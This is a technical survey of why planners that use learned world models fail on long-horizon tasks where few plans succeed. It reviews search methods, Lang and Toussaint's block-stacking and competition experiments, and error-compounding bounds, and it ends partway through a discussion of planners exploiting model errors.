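# Long-horizon planning with learned world models when few plans can succeed

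## How a planner uses a learned model

A planner is a program that chooses actions by predicting their consequences. For a long time, people wrote the predicting part by hand, as equations of motion or a purpose-built simulator. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) dates this practice to the control theory of the 1960s and 1970s. Many newer planners instead use a world model, which is a function, usually a neural network, that learns from recorded experience to predict what follows from an action in a given situation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world in their minds and try out actions there first.

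Planners of this kind do well when the goal is close. They often fail when the goal is many steps away and only a few sequences of actions reach it. Researchers have offered several competing explanations.

### The parts of a planner

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where each block lies and what the robot is holding. A model takes a state and an action and returns the next state or, if the outcome is random, a probability for each possible next state. The probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s is written P(s′ | s, a). The states, actions and transition probabilities, together with a reward for reaching desirable states, form a Markov decision process.

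There are usually too many states to list. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (Lang and Toussaint, 2014; first published in 2010), which studies a simulated robot that handles blocks and balls, gives the example of five objects and three relations that may hold between any two of them. That already allows 2^75 states. The planner therefore simulates what could follow from the current state instead of computing a best action for every state. It applies the model to the current state and the first action, feeds the predicted state back in with the second action, and so on. This simulated trajectory is called a rollout, and the number of steps simulated is the planning horizon.

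To compare rollouts, the planner needs a numerical score for ranking candidate plans. Lang and Toussaint add up the predicted probability that the goal holds at each step of the plan, with less weight on later steps. Other researchers use a cost, where lower is better.

When the input is a camera image, predicting every pixel of the next image is wasteful, so a latent world model predicts a learned numerical summary instead. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) describes a system with two networks. The encoder turns an image into a compact list of numbers, called the latent state, and the predictor takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. To plan, the system encodes an image of the goal as a latent state z_g and uses the predictor to roll each candidate plan forward to a final latent state ẑ_H. It then scores the plan by the squared distance ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²,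 where smaller is better. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that planners built this way rank candidates only by that distance. If the encoder gives nearly the same numbers to two situations that differ in something the task depends on, the planner scores them nearly equally.

In one of the LeWorldModel test tasks, a dot must travel from one room to a spot in the next through a single door. Each prediction advances five time steps and a plan covers five predictions, so the planning horizon is 25 time steps. Each test starts from a moment in a recorded trajectory, and the goal is the state 25 steps later in the same recording, which guarantees that the goal is reachable. That gap is the goal offset. Here it equals the planning horizon, but a planner can also plan 25 steps ahead toward a goal that is 100 steps away.

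### Defects of the model, and plain chance

A learned model can be defective in at least three ways, and they call for different repairs.

A learned model can be inaccurate. For example, it may predict that a push will move a block two centimetres when the block actually moves three. The Physical Intelligence Team distinguishes model bias, which is error that appears even in situations like those in the training data, from distribution shift, which is error that appears because the agent has moved into situations unlike them. Either kind can grow from step to step in a rollout, because each prediction becomes the input to the next.

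A model can also be partial, with no real prediction for some situations or outcomes. In one rule that Lang and Toussaint's robot learns, grabbing a ball that sits on a cube puts the ball in the robot's hand with probability 0.7, drops it on the table with probability 0.2, and has an unspecified outcome with probability 0.1. If no single rule covers an action in some situation, a default rule applies, and it leaves the outcome unknown. Their planners sensibly skip such actions, but they then miss any plan that needs one. A neural network outputs a prediction for any input, however far from its training data, so its gaps are hidden. Training several predictors and comparing their outputs can reveal these gaps. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) penalizes plans according to how much the predictors disagree, which steers the search back toward situations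 that the data covered.

Finally, a model can be noisy, in the sense that its predictions contain random error left over from learning. Suppose an action works 95 percent of the time and the robot has tried it twenty times. The robot could easily have seen 18 successes, or 20, and its model would then hold 0.90 or 1.00 where the truth is 0.95. More data shrinks this error. (Lang and Toussaint use the word "noise" for the outcomes their rules leave open. In the terms used here, those make a rule partial.)

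Even a perfect model includes the real randomness in the world, which training cannot remove. If a ball slips from the robot's hand two times in ten, a perfect model gives that outcome a probability of 0.2. A planner using this model would still sometimes drop the ball, but it could use that probability to favor a plan that depends less on the grab.

### Ways to search

Given a model and a score, the planner still has to choose which plans to simulate. It can simulate every possible plan only when the plans are very short.

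**Look-ahead trees.** The planner puts the present state at the root of a tree, considers every available action, and for each one draws a few possible next states from the model. It repeats this from each of those states down to a fixed depth. Then it works backwards: the value of an action is the average over its sampled outcomes, and the value of a state is that of its best action. This method, sparse sampling, has an attractive property, which *Monte Carlo *-Minimax Search* (2013) describes: the number of samples needed per action does not depend on how many states the world has. It does depend badly on depth. With a actions, b samples for each and depth d, the lowest level of the tree has (ab)^d states, so 10 actions, 4 samples and 4 steps come to 2,560,000 in Lang and Toussaint's calculation, all to choose one action. A variant called UCT (Upper Confidence Bounds applied to Trees) grows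 the tree unevenly. It runs simulated episodes from the root, and once it has tried every action in a state it takes the one with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c·√(log n(s) / n(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the average result of action a so far, n(s) counts the visits to the state, n(s, a) counts the times UCT has taken that action there, and c sets how much weight the second term carries. That term is large for actions with few trials, so UCT spends most of its effort on promising branches without abandoning the others for good.

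**Random sampling of action sequences.** A simpler method than tree search is to sample whole sequences of actions, score each one and keep the best. The PRADA planner of Lang and Toussaint does this, but at each step it favours actions for which its rules are likely to give a definite prediction, given where the earlier actions have probably led. It carries approximate probabilities forward through the sequence instead of sampling outcomes one at a time, so a single pass estimates how likely the plan is to reach the goal. Unlike a tree, a fixed sequence cannot hold a different next action for each outcome, so it has to be good on average across the possible outcomes.

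The **cross-entropy method (CEM)** is the usual search in the latent planners of 2026. It began as a technique for estimating the probabilities of rare events, according to *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues, 2020). The planner draws a batch of action sequences from a bell curve, rolls each one out in the model, and keeps the few with the lowest cost, called the elites. It then moves and narrows the curve to fit the elites and draws again. For the hardest setting in LeWorldModel, each search runs 30 rounds, drawing 300 sequences and keeping 30 in each, for a total of 9,000 rollouts. When actions are discrete options, a categorical version replaces the curve with a table of probabilities for each step of the plan. With five options, each probability starts at one fifth, and after each round the planner replaces it with that option's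 frequency among the elites.

CEM uses the model both to pick the final plan and to decide where to sample next, as *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026) stresses. If the model scores some bad sequences too favourably in the first batch, those become elites and the next batch clusters around them. Good sequences then become less likely to be sampled, even ones that the model would have scored correctly. Standard CEM also draws the action at each step independently of the others, which matters over long distances because pushes in opposite directions tend to cancel. Pinneri and colleagues compare the resulting motion to that of a particle jostled at random.

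**Gradient-based planning.** If the model is a neural network, the planner can calculate how a small change to each action would change the predicted cost. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The planner starts with random actions, rolls them out in the model, measures the distance to the goal, adjusts every action slightly to reduce that distance, and repeats. Because the planner calculates which way to change each action, it can need far fewer rollouts than sampling does. But it can get stuck on a plan that no small change improves, even when a very different plan would be better, and the calculation becomes unstable over long rollouts. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) names these as the two main obstacles. Agrawal and colleagues add that the method tends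 to produce action sequences that look good in the model but fail in the real environment.

### Carrying out the plan

The simplest way to use the plan that the search returns is open-loop execution, in which the robot carries out the whole plan without observing the results. In closed-loop execution, the robot observes the results along the way and the planner replans from what happened. The standard form of closed-loop execution is model predictive control, which repeats a cycle of planning several steps ahead, executing the first few, and observing the result.

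Planners differ widely in how many actions they execute before replanning. Cai and colleagues execute one action and then search again. Sobal and colleagues do the same by default, and report that replanning less often saves time but reduces accuracy somewhat. The LeWorldModel planner executes all 25 time steps of its plan before observing again, so it gets two plans per attempt at the two-room task, which allows 50 steps in total. Its designers call this model predictive control, although execution within each plan is open-loop.

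Planners also differ in what they keep between searches. Lang and Toussaint's planners replan from scratch for every action. Pinneri and colleagues start each search from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step. This saves work if the previous plan was good, but it can also keep the search close to a bad plan.

### A task with one right plan

In an invented example of the difficulty, a robot must take T actions in one exact order. Each step has five options, and only one is right. The right action works with probability 0.95, independently at each step. This randomness is part of the task itself, so even a perfect model would include it. The robot reaches the goal only if it chooses all T actions correctly and every one works.

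| Steps (T) | Possible sequences (5^T), of which one can succeed | Chance that the right sequence works (0.95^T) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.60 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 0.36 |

Each time T increases by one step, the share of plans that can succeed falls to a fifth of its value. At T = 10, the 9,000 rollouts of a large CEM search would cover less than a thousandth of the sequences, even if no two were alike. The chance that the right plan works falls more slowly, by 5 percent per step, but more search cannot raise it. A planner that found the right sequence every time and executed it open-loop would still fail in 40 percent of attempts at T = 10 and in 64 percent at T = 20.

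Closed-loop execution may help with the second quantity. If a failed action leaves everything as it was, the robot can notice the failure and try again. But noticing the failure doesn't help if it has knocked the last part off the table, because the robot is then at a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal.

Suppose the robot fails at T = 20 far more often than chance would explain. Its model may mispredict the effect of the twelfth action, so that the right plan appears to fail in simulation. Or the model may be accurate, but the search never sampled the right plan. Perhaps the search did sample it, but the score measures resemblance to a picture of the goal, and a plan that fails produced a closer match. Twenty separate choices may also be too many for any search of reasonable size, in which case the planner should have been choosing among longer pieces of behaviour.

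*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a success rate measures the model and the planner together. The rate alone therefore does not show which one caused a failure. The paper calls a failure a search error if another planner with the same model, cost function and number of rollouts would have avoided it, and a model error otherwise. This division is useful, but it counts failures caused by a misleading cost function as model errors, and it does not show whether the plan needed so many steps. A long-range failure could come from the model, the search, the cost function or the length of the plan.

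## The 2010 experiments with learned rules for moving blocks

In 2010, Lang and Toussaint reported an early case of long-range failure in experiments with world models of about ten learned rules each. Their planners did well on many tasks, but badly when a task needed a very long plan and only a few plans had any chance of working. Lang and Toussaint also wrote that intermediate rewards, given for progress before the goal, avoid the problem. Both claims appear in a short summary of benchmark results, and the evidence for the failure is much better than the evidence for the remedy.

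### What the rules contain

*Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling, 2007) introduced the kind of rule that Lang and Toussaint's robot learns. Each rule covers one type of action in one type of situation. Its context lists the conditions that must hold, for example that X is a ball and lies on a cube Y. The rule also gives the possible outcomes, each with a probability. An outcome lists only what changes, and everything else stays the same. X and Y can stand for any objects, so the robot can apply a rule to cubes it has never handled.

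The robot chooses only X, and the rule identifies Y as whatever is under X. This keeps the number of possible actions down. With ten objects, there are 10 ways to fill in one letter and 100 ways to fill in two.

Some results are too rare or too messy to list. When a tall stack topples, for example, the blocks can land in a huge number of arrangements. Pasula and colleagues group such results into a noise outcome, which has a probability but no description. The default rule does the same for situations that no single rule covers.

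The learning program starts with the default rule alone, so at first it treats every change it has recorded as noise. It then tries adding, trimming and splitting rules, and at each step it makes the change that most improves

S = Σ log P(s′ | s, a) − α · (total number of conditions and effects in the rules).

The first term rewards rules that make the recorded results likely. The second penalizes long rules, and Pasula and colleagues set α to 0.5. Any particular result that a rule leaves to noise gets a tiny probability in the first term (one in ten million in their experiments), so explaining it properly improves the score greatly unless the explanation takes too many words. The program evaluates only one change ahead, so it can settle on a rule set that is good but not the best.

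Such a model is approximate, because the program estimates the probabilities from limited experience and the length penalty can merge situations that differ. The noise outcome and the default rule also make it incomplete, but these gaps turned out to be useful. When Pasula and colleagues removed the noise outcome, the program had to account for every accident in its data, and a robot planning with the resulting rules did about as well as one that did nothing. With the noise outcome, the robot scored close to a person directing the gripper, who averaged 16.2, compared with 9.2 for doing nothing.

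When a simulated action leads to a noise outcome, the planner needs some state to continue from. Pasula and colleagues' planner uses the unchanged state and multiplies its value by 0.75. They admit that this is a guess. A toppled tower, for example, sets back a robot building a tall stack but helps one trying to get every block onto the table. They also say that their planner, which searches a sparse-sampling tree four steps deep, will not solve hard combinatorial problems.

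### Sampling outcomes or carrying probabilities forward

Lang and Toussaint compare that sparse-sampling tree (SST) with UCT and with their own planner, PRADA. SST and UCT sample outcomes, so each simulated step ends in one definite state. PRADA samples only actions and carries forward a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the state of the world.

The difference matters when an important outcome is rare. In one of their examples, an agent is trying to escape from a room with two locked doors. A blow breaks the wooden door with probability 0.05 and the iron door with probability 0.001. A planner that samples outcomes may simulate many blows before it finds that the wooden door is 50 times more likely to break. PRADA gets both probabilities by considering each action once.

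To evaluate one plan, a tree planner has to follow several outcomes at every step, so the work grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The work for PRADA's single pass grows only in proportion to the length. The search is still hard for all three planners, because the number of possible plans also grows exponentially with length. Lang and Toussaint prove that PRADA can sample any action sequence that SST or UCT can.

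PRADA pays for its speed with an approximation. An exact belief would need a probability for every possible state, and there are far too many states. PRADA instead keeps one probability for each fact, such as "a is on b", and treats the facts as independent of one another. It handles a noise outcome in the same spirit, by giving each changeable fact a small chance of changing. In symbols, its score for a plan of length T is

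Q = Σ γ^t · P(the goal holds after t steps), summed from t = 0 to T,

where γ, which reduces the weight of later steps, was 0.95 in the robot experiments.

**A plan with two actions.** Lang and Toussaint work through a small case. Cube a lies on cube b, b lies on cube c, and c lies on the table. The goal is to have b on top of a. The obvious plan is grab(b), which pulls b out from under a, followed by puton(a), which puts b on a. The rule for grabbing a cube with another cube on top has these outcomes:

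| Probability | Result of grab(b) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | The robot holds b, and a drops onto c |
| 0.3 | The robot holds b, and a falls onto the table |
| 0.2 | The robot fails to hold b, which lands on the table with a still on it |

After grab(b), the robot holds b with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The rule for puton(a) applies only if the robot is holding a cube, and the action then always succeeds. With the remaining probability of 0.2, the hand is empty and PRADA predicts no change. The predicted probability of reaching the goal is therefore 0.8, which is also the true value.

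PRADA does make an error along the way. If the grab fails, b is on the table and a is on b. Each of these facts has probability 0.2 and they always occur together, so the chance that both hold is 0.2. PRADA multiplies the two probabilities as if the facts were independent and gets 0.04.

The error does no harm here, but it can make planning fail in other cases. Suppose the goal is for two facts to be either both true or both false. One action always makes them match and another always makes them differ, but each fact is true half the time after either action. PRADA gives both actions the same score, though one always succeeds and the other always fails. Its predictions can therefore be wrong even if every rule is right. Lang and Toussaint suppose that the planner still works well because it only needs to rank plans correctly, which it can do even with wrong probabilities.

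PRADA easily finds the two-action plan. Its first action is equally likely to be any of three possible grabs, and after grab(b) it chooses puton(a) with probability 0.225, so it draws this pair in about 7.5 percent of its samples. A safer plan, which always works, takes four actions: grab(a), put it on the table, grab(b), put it on a. If γ is 0.95 and the robot does nothing after it finishes, the two-action plan has the higher score Q when the planner looks up to 14 steps ahead, and the safer plan has the higher score when it looks 15 or more steps ahead.

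A-PRADA (Adaptive PRADA) adds a clean-up stage. It takes PRADA's best sequence, tries leaving out each action in turn, and drops the action for good if the predicted value rises. For example, a sampled plan to pick up a blue ball might start by moving an unrelated red cube, and A-PRADA would remove that action. The shorter plan reaches the goal sooner and, in a world where towers topple easily, gives the robot fewer chances to knock something over.

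### Three tasks for a simulated robot

The robot works at a simulated table with realistic physics. It can grab an object, put what it holds on something else, or do nothing. Piles can topple, and an object that falls off the table is out of reach for the rest of the trial.

Lang and Toussaint collected 500 experiences for each rule set, each consisting of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. The actions were random, with a slight bias towards building high piles, in a world of six cubes and four balls. The three resulting rule sets had 9, 10 and 10 rules. Every setting had 45 trials, one for each combination of three rule sets, five arrangements of objects and three random seeds. Their baseline was FF-Replan, which ignores outcome probabilities and plans again only when something unexpected happens.

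In the easiest task, the robot built high towers and its reward was the average height of the objects. Nearly any stacking raises the reward, so there are many good plans and they can be short. UCT, PRADA and A-PRADA did about equally well, with rewards of 17.7, 16.2 and 16.8 in worlds of ten objects. SST got 16.5 at its best but took more than two hours per trial, while the others took about half a minute.

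Next the robot had to clear the table by sorting objects into towers of one colour. An object counted only when its tower held every object of that colour, and building a tower of four takes six actions. With ten objects, PRADA now outscored UCT by 12.8 to 10.1, and A-PRADA earned 13.9. SST did not finish a trial in eight hours.

The hardest task was to turn a tower upside down. The robot has to grab and place every cube at least once, so a tower of five cubes takes at least 10 actions and a tower of seven takes at least 14. Very few plans work. To make the results more reliable, Lang and Toussaint did not let the robot pull cubes out from under others. A trial failed after 50 actions, or as soon as a cube fell off the table. The success rates were:

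| Planner | 5 cubes | 6 cubes | 7 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.00 | – | – |
| UCT | 0.38 | 0.00 | – |
| PRADA | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| A-PRADA | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| FF-Replan, learned rules | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FF-Replan, hand-edited rules, all outcomes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| FF-Replan, hand-edited rules, likeliest outcome only | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

(A dash means that there is no result.)

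UCT seems to have failed because of its search. It had the same learned rules as PRADA, and its planning horizon was exactly the length of the shortest solution. With five cubes, UCT's successful trials took about 42 minutes on average, while PRADA needed 27 seconds, even though its horizon was twice as long as necessary. With six cubes, UCT never succeeded, even with more than four hours of planning. Lang and Toussaint explain that UCT is very unlikely to simulate an episode with exactly the right actions and outcomes. As a hypothetical example, if each of ten correct actions works with probability 0.8, only about 11 percent of the episodes with those actions would end at the goal. PRADA does not sample outcomes, so it has to draw the right actions only once.

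With six cubes, most of PRADA's failed trials ended because a cube fell off the table, not because the planner could find no action. The physics didn't make these failures inevitable, since FF-Replan with edited rules succeeded in all 45 trials with six cubes. It took an average of 12.0 actions, the minimum, while PRADA's successful trials took an average of 13.6. PRADA may have chosen riskier sequences, or the edited rules may have been better. There is no result for PRADA with the edited rules, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

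Lang and Toussaint made modest edits to the learned rules by hand, adding conditions on the type of object that the length penalty had led the learning program to leave out. Without these conditions, one rule might allow any object that the robot places on a tower to end up underneath another object when the tower topples, though only a cube can do that. Rules this general make many senseless actions look possible. They hurt FF-Replan most, because it ignores how unlikely an outcome is. For example, it might "put a ball on the table" by placing the ball on a cube and relying on it to fall off. After the edits, success with five cubes went from 0.02 to 1.00.

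Editing only the rules changed FF-Replan's results more than any switch of planner did on this task. Flawed rules can therefore make an otherwise working search fail, as happened with FF-Replan, but search can also fail with rules that are good enough for another planner, as happened with UCT. The same edits helped FF-Replan little on high towers, where its reward stayed below half of UCT's. FF-Replan also had to pick one particular arrangement as its goal there, since it cannot handle a goal like "the higher the better".

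With 45 trials, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.07. The gap between UCT and PRADA with five cubes is much larger than that, but the gap between PRADA and A-PRADA is not. The exact rate of decline also seems to depend on the set-up. An earlier version of the test, in Lang and Toussaint's *Approximate Inference for Planning in Stochastic Relational Worlds* (2009), used different rule sets, three sizes of block and a longer horizon for the taller towers. In that version, PRADA's success rate fell from 0.84 with five blocks to 0.42 with six, and was 0.47 with seven.

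The three tasks are also hard to interpret as a test of long horizons because, as plans get longer from one task to the next, good plans get rarer and rewards come later. The robot is rewarded for nearly every block it stacks in the first task, for every completed colour in the second, and only for the finished tower in the third. Any of these changes could have made the tasks harder.

### Competition problems with exact rules

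Errors in the learned rules could explain at least some of the robot's failures, but they cannot explain the failures in the second set of experiments, which used problems from the uncertainty part of the 2008 International Planning Competition. The competition's organizers had defined each problem in a formal language called PPDDL (probabilistic planning domain definition language), and those definitions were also the true dynamics of the test. Lang and Toussaint converted the definitions into rules instead of learning the rules.

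Converting the PPDDL domains into rules is mostly mechanical. In Exploding Blocksworld, a block that has not yet detonated has a 2/5 chance of detonating and destroying the table when the agent puts it down. PPDDL expresses this as one action containing a condition, while the converted version uses two rules, one for blocks that can still detonate and one for blocks that cannot. Lang and Toussaint left out two domains, SysAdmin and Schedule, because their actions affect many objects at once, which the rules cannot express. They also skipped part of a third domain because its goal descriptions were faulty.

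They ran 100 trials per problem, with a limit of about 50 actions in most domains, and planned every action from scratch. The competition favoured a different approach, in which a planner does most of its work before the first trial and reuses it afterwards. For this reason, among others, they compare their planners with the competitors only in general terms. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

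| Problem | SST | UCT | PRADA | A-PRADA | Actions per PRADA success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and Rescue 1 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 100 | 10.5 |
| Search and Rescue 9 | – | 30 | 63 | 65 | 27.5 |
| Triangle Tireworld 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6.4 |
| Triangle Tireworld 4 | – | 82 | 6 | 4 | 17.5 |
| Blocksworld 1 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 63 | 23.0 |
| Blocksworld 3 | – | – | 10 | – | 21.5 |
| Boxworld 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 46.8 |
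| Boxworld 9 | – | – | 28 | 0 | 85.9 |

Blocksworld is the main evidence for the claim about long horizons and few plans. Lang and Toussaint report successes on only two of its 15 problems. Blocksworld is also the only domain in which their planners did worse than FF-Replan had in the competition. It has less randomness than the robot's table and fewer actions to choose from at each step, so neither randomness nor the number of actions explains the poor results.

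UCT gives the clearest evidence that planning can fail without errors in the model. It sampled outcomes from exact rules and still failed in all 100 trials of the first problem. The evidence from PRADA is a little weaker because, although its rules were also exact, it treated facts as independent, which could have caused some of its failures. Lang and Toussaint attribute the failures to the length of the plans and the small number that can work. This is plausible, but they do not report how often the planner sampled a plan that would have succeeded, which would settle the question.

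The results in Exploding Blocksworld fit their explanation. The domain is similar to ordinary Blocksworld with an added danger, yet PRADA succeeded in 14 to 100 percent of trials on seven of its problems. The successful trials took about 7 to 17 actions on average, compared with more than 20 in ordinary Blocksworld.

Triangle Tireworld, in which a car crosses a road network and may get a flat tyre, shows that tree search is not always worse when plans are long. PRADA had beaten UCT easily on the reverse tower, but here UCT overtook it as the problems grew. On the fourth problem UCT succeeded in 82 percent of trials and PRADA in 6 percent, although UCT needed about 25 minutes for each success. Lang and Toussaint suggest that UCT benefits from following single lines of play deep into the future, but they did not test this. None of their planners could handle the largest problems in the domain,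 and only three competitors could.

PRADA did best in Search and Rescue, where it matched the top competitors on all but the very large problems. SST also solved every trial of the first problem, but took 38 seconds per trial, while PRADA took one. Lang and Toussaint conjecture that the domain suits their planners because it requires care with probabilities but not looking very far ahead.

### The claim about intermediate rewards

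In Boxworld, the planner has to deliver boxes to different cities by truck and plane. PRADA solved every trial of the first problem even though each took about 47 actions, twice as many as in Blocksworld. This suggests that plan length is not the only source of difficulty.

Lang and Toussaint give two reasons for the success. Delivering one box hardly depends on delivering the others, and in most of the problems the planner gets a reward for each box delivered. When they sum up the benchmarks, they mention only the rewards.

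Boxworld requires long plans, but many different plans succeed because the deliveries are independent. That alone could explain much of the result. If two boxes travel on separate trucks and each delivery takes five actions, the planner can finish one delivery first or switch between them at any point, which gives 252 possible orders. In the reverse tower, by contrast, the robot has to take the cubes from the top down.

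The reported rewards also cast doubt on whether rewards for single deliveries explain the perfect score on problem 1. All trials on that problem succeeded, and the average reward was exactly 1.00. On problem 4, PRADA and A-PRADA succeeded in 28 and 60 percent of trials and earned average rewards of 0.3 and 0.6. One would expect these figures if both problems gave a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for single deliveries. Problem 9 clearly does reward partial progress, because A-PRADA never reached the goal there and still collected an average reward of 1,126. Comparing problems with and without such rewards would not settle the question, because the problems also differ in size and difficulty.

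A proper test would change only the rewards. Lang and Toussaint could have removed the delivery rewards from a Boxworld problem that has them, or rewarded the planner in Blocksworld for each block it put in the right place, but they did neither.

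## The view that prediction errors are to blame

The most common explanation for long-range failure is that the model's errors build up along the rollout. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) traces this to two sources. The model is imperfect, and from the second step onward its input is also wrong, because that input is its previous prediction. The input may even describe a state that can never occur, which no training data could have prepared the model for.

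### From error per step to error per plan

The simulation lemma, a standard result, bounds a model's error over a whole plan given its error at each step. It goes back to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). The error at each step is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the real and predicted probabilities of any event. If an action works with probability 0.95 and the model predicts 0.90, the distance is 0.05.

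Suppose the distance is at most e for every state and action. Imagine carrying out a plan of H steps twice from the same starting state, once in the real world and once in the model. While the two runs are in the same state, they can share their luck as far as possible, so that their next states differ with probability at most e. The chance that the runs separate at some point in H steps is therefore at most H·e. If they never separate, either both reach the goal or neither does. Hence

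|predicted success probability − true success probability| ≤ H·e.

The same argument works for a plan that collects a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The first reward depends on the starting state, which the model knows. The reward at step h comes after h − 1 predictions, so its expected value is off by at most (h − 1)·e. Adding these up gives

|predicted return − true return| ≤ e·(0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = e·H(H − 1)/2.

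This limit on the error grows with the square of H, but the largest possible return grows in proportion to H, so the limit as a share of that return grows only in proportion to H.

In the invented task with one right plan, each right action works with probability 0.95. If the model predicts 0.90, it gives the right 20-step plan a 0.12 probability of success, when the true value is 0.36. The lemma limits the error to 20 × 0.05 = 1.0, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A sharper version of the argument lowers the limit to 1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, still far above the actual error of 0.24. The lemma's limit can be much closer to the actual error in other cases. If every right action always worked and the model predicted 0.99, the error over 20 steps would be 0.18 and the limit 0.20.

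If the model puts the right plan's chance of success at 12 percent and every other plan's at zero, the planner still picks the right plan. But an estimate that low can lead it to choose a worse alternative. Suppose the robot could also press a button that takes it to the goal 20 percent of the time, and the model has this probability right. The planner would press the button, and its success rate would drop from 36 to 20 percent.

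A partial model can harm planning more with no more error on average. Suppose a model is perfect for 19 of the 20 right actions but leaves out the successful outcome of the other, because that outcome never occurred in training. The error is 0.95 at one step and zero at the rest, which averages slightly less than 0.05. But the model gives the right plan a success probability of zero, the same as every wrong plan.

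In an experiment in *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026), an agent in a small grid world had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers trained a neural network on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. When the agent did pick it up, the network's output for "carrying the key" was 0.19, and the planner treated anything below 0.5 as "no". So in simulation, every plan that crossed the wall failed at the door, and the agent never reached the goal. Other models with about the same total error succeeded 97 percent of the time.

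### When errors multiply

Total variation suits outcomes like "the robot holds the block". It is too strict for positions, because a model that is always a millimetre off never predicts the exact state and so has the maximum error of 1. Distance is a better measure for positions.

Let ε be the largest distance between the predicted and the actual next state when the model starts from a real state. Let L be the largest factor by which the model can stretch the gap between two states when it applies the same action to both. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. If the rollout is already a distance d_t from the truth, the model stretches that gap to at most L·d_t and adds a new error of at most ε. After H steps,

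d_H ≤ ε·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

With an error of one millimetre per step, the limits are:

| L | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 mm | 4.9 mm | 5.0 mm |
| 1.0 | 5 mm | 20 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.2 | 7.4 mm | 187 mm | 45 m |

When L is below 1, old errors shrink at each step, and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L). A marble in a bowl behaves this way because it settles at the bottom wherever it starts, whereas small errors grow for a pencil balanced on its tip. *Multi-Timestep Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that a physical system's stability affects how its model's errors grow. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for small disturbances, in which a change to one predicted state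 is multiplied by the model's sensitivity at every step between that state and a later one.

Small errors in position lead to small errors in value only if the value changes smoothly from state to state. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives this as a sufficient condition. For rewards that change smoothly, Asadi and colleagues derive a bound with the same factor H(H − 1)/2 as before. This factor is correct if the model does not stretch distances; otherwise the bound grows faster. Many tasks in which few plans succeed are not smooth. A peg that is a millimetre off may miss its hole, and the value then falls from 1 to 0.

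### How a search finds the errors

The limits above apply to a single plan chosen in advance. A planner compares many plans and takes the one with the highest predicted score, so it tends to pick plans that the model overrates. Researchers call this exploiting the model's errors. If 9,000 plans are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average exceed the plan's true value by nearly four standard deviations of the error.

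Exploitation is a bigger danger when successes are rare. In the earlier task, each step has five options and only one sequence is right. Here we ignore random outcomes and assume that the model always predicts success for the right plan, and wrongly predicts success for each failing plan with a probability of one in a million.

| Steps | Failing plans | Expected false positives | Share of predicted successes that are real |
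|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,124 | 0.003 | 99.7% |
| 8 | 390,624 | 0.39 | 72% |
| 10 | 9,765,624 | 9.8 | 9% |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | about 95 million | about 1 in 95 million |

The model is equally reliable in every row. The results get worse because there are more failing plans for each one that works, just as a good medical test gives mostly false alarms when the disease is rare enough. Sampling more plans at random does not improve the ratio of working plans to false positives, since it finds more of both. A small search will usually find neither. At 10 steps, 9,000 random plans would contain an average of 0.009 false positives and 0.0009 working plans.

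This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the false-positive rate stays the same as plans get longer. Suppose instead that the model mistakes a wrong action for a right one 1 percent of the time, independently for each wrong action at each step, and predicts success only when every action in a plan looks right. It would then have to make three separate mistakes to predict success for a plan with three wrong actions. The expected number of false positives is (1 + 4 × 0.01)^T − 1, or 0.48 at 10 steps and 1.19 at 20. Nearly half of the predicted successes at 20 steps would be real.

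The steep fall in the table therefore requires a kind of error that can make a failing plan appear to succeed, whatever else the plan contains. A model that lets the robot pass through a wall has such an error, and so did the rules that let FF-Replan "put a ball on the table" by counting on the ball to fall off a cube. How common these errors are in a learned model has to be measured.

### Evidence that planners exploit errors

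Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, looked for exploitable errors near recorded actions. They changed a recorded action slightly in the direction that brought the model's prediction closer to the recorded result. When they carried out the changed action in the simulator, it ended farther from that result than the original action had. If the recorded result had been the goal, the planner would have preferred the worse action. They checked 10,000 steps in each of four environments and found such misleading actions in all four.

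Part of this result is nearly inevitable. In a deterministic simulator, the recorded action leads exactly to the recorded result, so almost any other action must end farther from it. With an imperfect model, some small change to the action will usually bring the predicted result closer to the recorded one.

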